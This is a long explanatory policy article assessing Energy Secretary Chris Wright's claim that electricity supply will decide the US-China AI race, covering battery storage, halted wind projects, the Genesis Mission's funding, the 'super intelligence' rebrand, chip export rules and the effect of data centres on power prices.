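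His argument about batteries is partly out of date. He told the Council that all the batteries in the country, including those in electric cars, could store five minutes of the grid's output. He repeated the figure a year later in his Heatmap interview, according to Pedretti's notes in *Energy Pod Log #5* (2026). The country generates about 500 gigawatts on average, so five minutes of output is roughly 40 gigawatt-hours. Voltgrid News reported that American energy storage had passed 200 gigawatt-hours by November 2026, which is about 24 minutes of output, not counting cars.

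Wright could fairly reply that 24 minutes is far short of the three or four days of the Texas winter storm he mentioned. He also said that making wind and solar available around the clock with storage multiplies their cost by 5 to 15. But the 55.7 GW battery fleet can be useful without carrying the whole grid for days. It can cover a few hours of high demand, when an extra data centre would otherwise cause a shortage, and recharge afterwards. It would help much less in a long cold spell with little wind or sun, when the country does need the firm plants Wright wants.

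His critics' best argument is about speed. At the Council, a member named Henri Barkey asked why the administration was stopping wind farms in which companies had already invested billions. The Interior Department had just halted Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. Wright called the question legitimate and said he shared the concern. He defended the pause by citing whales, fisheries, coastal opposition and the danger that a drone swarm could hide among the turbines. None of those reasons concerns output at peak demand. A federal judge allowed work to resume later that month.

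Senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse made a similar complaint in December 2025, when they suspended talks on a permitting bill after the Interior Department halted five offshore wind projects. They said the administration would be responsible for the higher prices and lost competitiveness that followed.

Recent construction supports the critics. *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) reports that solar led new American power plants in 2026 "by a mile", followed by batteries, with few fossil fuel plants. Developers are increasingly building solar and batteries together, as *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (EIA, 2026) shows, which moves some solar power into the evening. *Rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables* (Walton, 2026) reports that EIA expects renewables to meet most of the growth in power demand while coal use falls,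 and companies to install more than 26 GW of batteries in 2027.

Wright told the Council that solar has a future and that DOE was supporting several battery projects, but he argued that wind no longer deserves subsidies after 33 years of them. Taylor and Reolfi found, however, that developers cancelled 13.1 GW of clean power projects in 2025, or 4.7% of those planned. That is a small share, and they do not attribute all of it to federal policy. Still, a government that believes a power shortage could make it lose the AI race has little reason to obstruct projects that are nearly finished.

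### Whether electricity is the only thing

If electricity alone decided the race, China would be winning easily. China's National Energy Administration reported that the country added more than 400 GW of capacity in 2024 and more than 500 GW in 2025. The United States added roughly 50 GW in 2025, and developers planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Most of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which Wright would not count, but China is also adding far more coal and gas capacity than the United States.

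China has not turned this advantage into a lead in computing. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Energy is abundant in China, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, and its best ones do less computing for each unit of electricity. The comparison covers only one site in each country and leaves out Chinese companies' computing abroad, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by electricity supply.

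American companies also still have the best models. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in its top three. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but Chinese companies lead among models that anyone can download and run.

None of this directly refutes Wright, because his claim was about what could hold America back. China has plenty of power but too few good chips. America has much better access to chips, so power could be its bottleneck. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, described this problem in November 2025, when he said he had chips in stock but not enough powered buildings to plug them into.

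But C. C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in January 2026 that his customers had arranged their power years ahead and that their bottleneck was his chips. Nadella and Wei could both be right about their own situations, since the scarcest input differs between companies and changes within months. Nadella was also talking about finished buildings near a power supply, which require more than generating capacity.

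Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) that electricity was unlikely to slow American AI much. Power is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so companies can afford to pay well above the normal price for it. They can also install their own gas turbines, or solar panels and batteries, rather than wait for the grid. On this view, a shortage would make AI more expensive and delay some sites, but would not come close to preventing American leadership. A year's delay could still matter if the two countries' models are only months apart, which is probably the best argument for Wright's urgency.

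Wright is wrong to say "only." The United States could build all 178 GW and still fall behind if it lost access to chips from Taiwan, or if Chinese companies found a way to train equally good models with much less computing.

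## How the claim fits Trump administration policy

Wright shares most of his message with the rest of the administration. On 23 January 2025, eleven days before the Senate confirmed Wright, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, in which he promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, quoted in a House hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), lists its purposes as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Wright had given economic competitiveness and national security as his reasons at his confirmation hearing, eight days before Trump signed the order.

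The plan that followed in July 2025, *Winning the Race*, came from White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, the president's AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. *Winning the Race* describes a race for global dominance that America must win. Like Wright, it argues that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built up its grid, and that AI dominance depends on changing that. It recommends keeping existing power plants from closing early and favouring plants that can run on demand.

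Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke of an AI race with China before Wright did and before the plan came out. At his confirmation hearing on 16 January 2025, he told senators that the United States would lose the "AI arms race" to China without more round-the-clock power. Wright, who had testified the day before, had not yet spoken of a race. Burgum now chairs the president's National Energy Dominance Council, with Wright as his deputy.

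Wright's own contribution is mostly emphasis and detail. He compared AI to the Manhattan Project nine months before the order creating the Genesis Mission did, although a commission advising Congress had done so earlier. His warning that America could become a "secondary nation" is more vivid than anything in the July plan, and the 178 GW target is his own. In September 2025 he also told technology companies to bring their own power, four months before Trump posted that data centres must "pay their own way" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The emergency orders for coal plants owe more to the president, who instructed the energy secretary in April 2025 to speed up the use of such orders.

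### The Genesis Mission

Wright's department takes part in the race most directly through the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who runs the mission, has said the national laboratories will try to reach that goal in half the time, according to Physics Today.

The Department of Energy's laboratories have supercomputers, large experimental machines and decades of data, but these are mostly used separately. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes a platform that would connect them. Researchers would train AI models on the combined data and use AI agents to propose and test hypotheses, with automated laboratories running some of the experiments.

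The department chose 26 challenges for the platform, including fusion, predicting water supplies and securing nuclear materials. One challenge directly serves Wright's energy policy because it aims to build reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. The largest award in the first round of projects, $60 million over three years, went to nuclear energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

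Genesis is a programme for using AI in science, and private companies would go on building the leading models without it. Even if it succeeded completely, it might not determine which country has the best AI. It would help more if winning were defined more broadly, as getting the most out of the technology.

Officials have announced several large sums for Genesis, and they are easy to confuse.

| Amount | What it is | Status |
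|---|---|---|
| $320 million | First awards, mostly to national laboratories | Announced December 2025 |
| $293 million | Competition for research teams | 278 projects selected in July 2026 |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | Pledged |
| $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help from industry | Pledged |
| $1.2 billion | Request for DOE's AI and quantum office in 2027 | Rejected by both chambers |
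| $467.8 million | Most that Genesis work could receive under a Senate draft | Awaiting a final budget |

Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reports the first awards, and Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports the pledges and the congressional figures. Agencies have to find most of the $5 billion in their existing budgets because Congress has not passed a separate budget for Genesis. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* treats the announcement as part of an effort to reshape science spending.

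After a year, Genesis has a platform, a consortium of about 70 organisations and 278 funded projects. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit groups 4. The department was still negotiating the awards when it announced them in July, so it is too early to expect discoveries from the projects. Gil told Wilkinson that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to get existing data into a form that AI can use.

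The think tank IFP supports the Genesis programme but wants it to narrow its goals. It points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis has 26, and that building a general platform for scientists is a different job from solving particular energy problems. It recommends a handful of targets that Congress can measure, such as cutting the cost of nuclear cleanup by a set amount. Narrowing the list would be politically difficult because each laboratory and each member of Congress would want to keep their own challenge.

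### The supercomputers

Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago will get two supercomputers, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and the 10,000-chip Equinox. Oak Ridge is getting a third, Lux. In *Written Testimony of Secretary Christopher Wright* (2026), submitted to the House science committee the day after his Atlantic Council appearance, Wright wrote that "America must lead in AI" and asked for $1.2 billion to support AI supercomputers at the two laboratories.

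According to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026), the requested money would pay for running the machines, upgrading the buildings and power supplies around them, and some work on quantum computing. It would come from funds that Congress set aside for hydrogen projects under President Biden.

Solstice would be very large for a scientific computer, but the AI industry's largest sites hold several times as many chips. IFP notes that companies are investing more than $100 billion in new data centres, and suggests that the department may do more good by coordinating research and taking early risks than by trying to keep up. IFP also reports that China recently built the most powerful machine for conventional scientific computing, a field in which the laboratories have long been strong. Gil, who has been especially vocal about a gap in the government's AI computing,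 told Tech Policy Press that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time."

### Whether Genesis takes money from other science

The budget that requests $1.2 billion for AI and quantum computing would also cut the Department of Energy's (DOE) Office of Science, the country's largest funder of physical science, by $1.1 billion, or 13%. DOE's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the new total as $7.14 billion. Wright cited that total in his testimony without saying that it was a cut. Zhang found that the request would even reduce mathematics and computing research, the field AI grew out of. The House committee responded with a 1% increase for the office, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026).

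The $1.2 billion for the supercomputers would come from hydrogen funds, not from the proposed cut. The stronger complaint is about money that DOE has already moved. The Biophysical Society (2026) told its members in April that about 10% of the Office of Science's existing research budgets will go to Genesis, so researchers will face stiffer competition for ordinary grants. In the petition *Support for research in nuclear physics*, nuclear physicists wrote that officials had told them to expect most research budgets in their field to fall by a third in 2026. They blamed this partly on the lack of a separate budget for Genesis and partly on how DOE read an instruction from Congress to prioritize running facilities.

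*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil "pushed back" on accounts that his office diverted research funds. He has also asked for more money all year. In June he told Axios that Genesis needs larger research budgets and a bipartisan law to outlast the current administration (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In November he told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

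The critics have the stronger case so far. IFP, which wants Genesis to succeed, also finds that most of the program's money comes from DOE's regular budget, though Congress added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency in the 2025 tax and spending law. Some of the redirected money goes back to universities through the new projects. But DOE chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, fewer than 6%, and physicists who had no use for AI in their work had little reason to apply. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of federal research and cannot replace the work of other agencies. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios himself said in July that total federal research funding would fall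 in 2027.

This weakens the race argument. If the country needs to stay ahead for decades, it also needs discoveries that nobody has yet connected with AI, and the Office of Science funds many of them.

### "Super Intelligence" on the department's website

On 22 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). Readers of DOE's website might now think that the department has joined a race to build machines far beyond human ability. Trump has called people who avoid the new term "the enemy", but some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

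Wright's department has changed most of its wording on AI. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* defines the term as a broad area of technology that includes machines able to make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", a definition that would include spam filters. The page still covers data centres on federal land, faster grid projects, scientific data and permits. One sentence still refers to "AI advancements", and the stated aim is still to "win the global AI race", almost exactly what Wright said at Oak Ridge in February 2025.

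The Department of Energy (DOE) was using the word "superintelligence" in its own way before Trump's order. DOE's page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* described plans for a "Scientific Superintelligence" laboratory, which would organise data from the national laboratories and use it to train models and run automated experiments. Neither page is evidence that the department is trying to build superintelligence in the sense that AI researchers use. But a foreign government might see them as evidence of such an effort, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought a state project to build superintelligence could provoke sabotage.

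The current page also lists safety work that Wright rarely mentions. The department tests whether AI models could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or carry out cyberattacks on the power grid.

### Selling chips to China

Of the administration's policies, its approach to chip exports, which the Commerce Department controls, fits least well with a race against China. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules. That summer it allowed the sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. He did not allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips, which Equinox and Solstice will use. Under the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule, officials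 decide on each H200 application separately, and sellers must show that the exports will not leave American customers short of chips.

Trump justified the H200 decision by pointing to American jobs and taxpayers. Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argue for such sales on more strategic grounds. They say Chinese companies that can buy good American chips will keep building on American technology, and Huawei will earn less to spend on catching up, while a complete ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market.

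That argument may be right over ten years, but it looks weaker over two or three years. The Commerce Department is easing China's bottleneck, which is chips, while Wright tries to ease America's. The administration's own July 2025 plan treated keeping advanced computing from adversaries as a matter of national security.

The administration has since tightened a different part of the rules. Chinese AI companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not need to import them. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. If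 that is right, a change in American chip rules could do more for the American lead, at least over Moonshot, than several new power plants.

The two policies are consistent if the aim is to sell China older chips under licence, for a fee, and to stop chips reaching it by routes the government does not control. But the administration would then be choosing how fast China advances, which is hard to reconcile with a race in which second place is a disaster. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

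### Who pays for the power

Wright wants the buildout to be popular as well as fast, so he has to convince people that it won't raise their electricity bills. In January 2026 he told Fox Business that companies such as Microsoft and Google wanted to pay for grid improvements and were "not the cause" of rising prices (Mishra, 2026, *Energy Secretary Wright Defends Data Centers*). By July he was predicting that data centres would lower prices.

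Large electricity customers can lower prices for everyone else in some conditions. Much of an electricity bill pays for power lines and plants that cost about the same however much people use them. A large customer that buys power day and night takes on a share of those costs, which leaves less for others to pay. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office, Google cites research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Wright's department oversees. The research found that average retail prices had fallen since 2019 in states where demand grew quickly, including Virginia and North Dakota.

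The effect reverses when the grid has no capacity to spare. The utility then has to build plants and lines for the new customer, and it may spread the cost across all its customers, as Fortune explains. Scarcity also raises the price paid to existing plants. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid region, holds auctions in which it pays owners to have plants ready for peak demand. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion the region would pay for 2025–26.

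Wright's warning of a shortage weakens his claim about prices, because new data centres are most likely to push prices up during a shortage. His optimism makes more sense for later years, after companies have built the plants he wants.

Heatmap's *U.S. Electricity Prices Keep Rising* reported that national prices were still going up in spring 2026. That alone does not prove data centres are responsible, because fuel, storms and ageing lines also raise bills. Wright blames Biden's energy policies, while Senator Heinrich, in an interview released by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026), blames Trump's. In *Energy Secretary Wright Says Data Centers Will Bring Power Prices Down*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) agrees with Wright that green policies raised prices but calls his forecast for data centres "bewildering".

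Wright's demand that hyperscalers bring their own power would protect other customers if the capacity is new. If a data centre instead contracts with an existing plant next door, the grid loses that plant's output. Energy Central's *Data centers should prepare to bring their own power, Wright says* reports that Neil Chatterjee, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, has warned that such arrangements could put data centres ahead of homes in extreme heat or cold.

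No national rule yet requires the companies to do what Wright asks. In March 2026 seven of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the administration's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to negotiate separate electricity rates and help make the grid more reliable. Trevor Higgins of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, told FedScoop that the pledge offers customers no guaranteed protection. Separate rates could work well, but they usually need approval from state regulators, who can make them binding.

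When Wright spoke at the Amazon Web Services summit on 30 June 2026, Gallup had already found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes, and a Yale survey had found that 60% of registered voters expected a local one to raise their bills. Wright told the audience that critics had "just heard one side of the story" and that short, honest conversations would change their minds. Combs reports that he urged the industry to "keep running" and predicted that a grassroots campaign would "roll over the opposition".

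Four months later, on 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and nearly every result went against the industry, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Campaigners chose where to hold many of these votes, so the results exaggerate how hostile the country is. But people who worry about water, noise or air pollution will not change their minds because a company pays for its own electricity. Local opposition, which more power plants would not have overcome, had already blocked about $18 billion of data centre projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion, according to figures from the research firm Data Center Watch cited by FedScoop.
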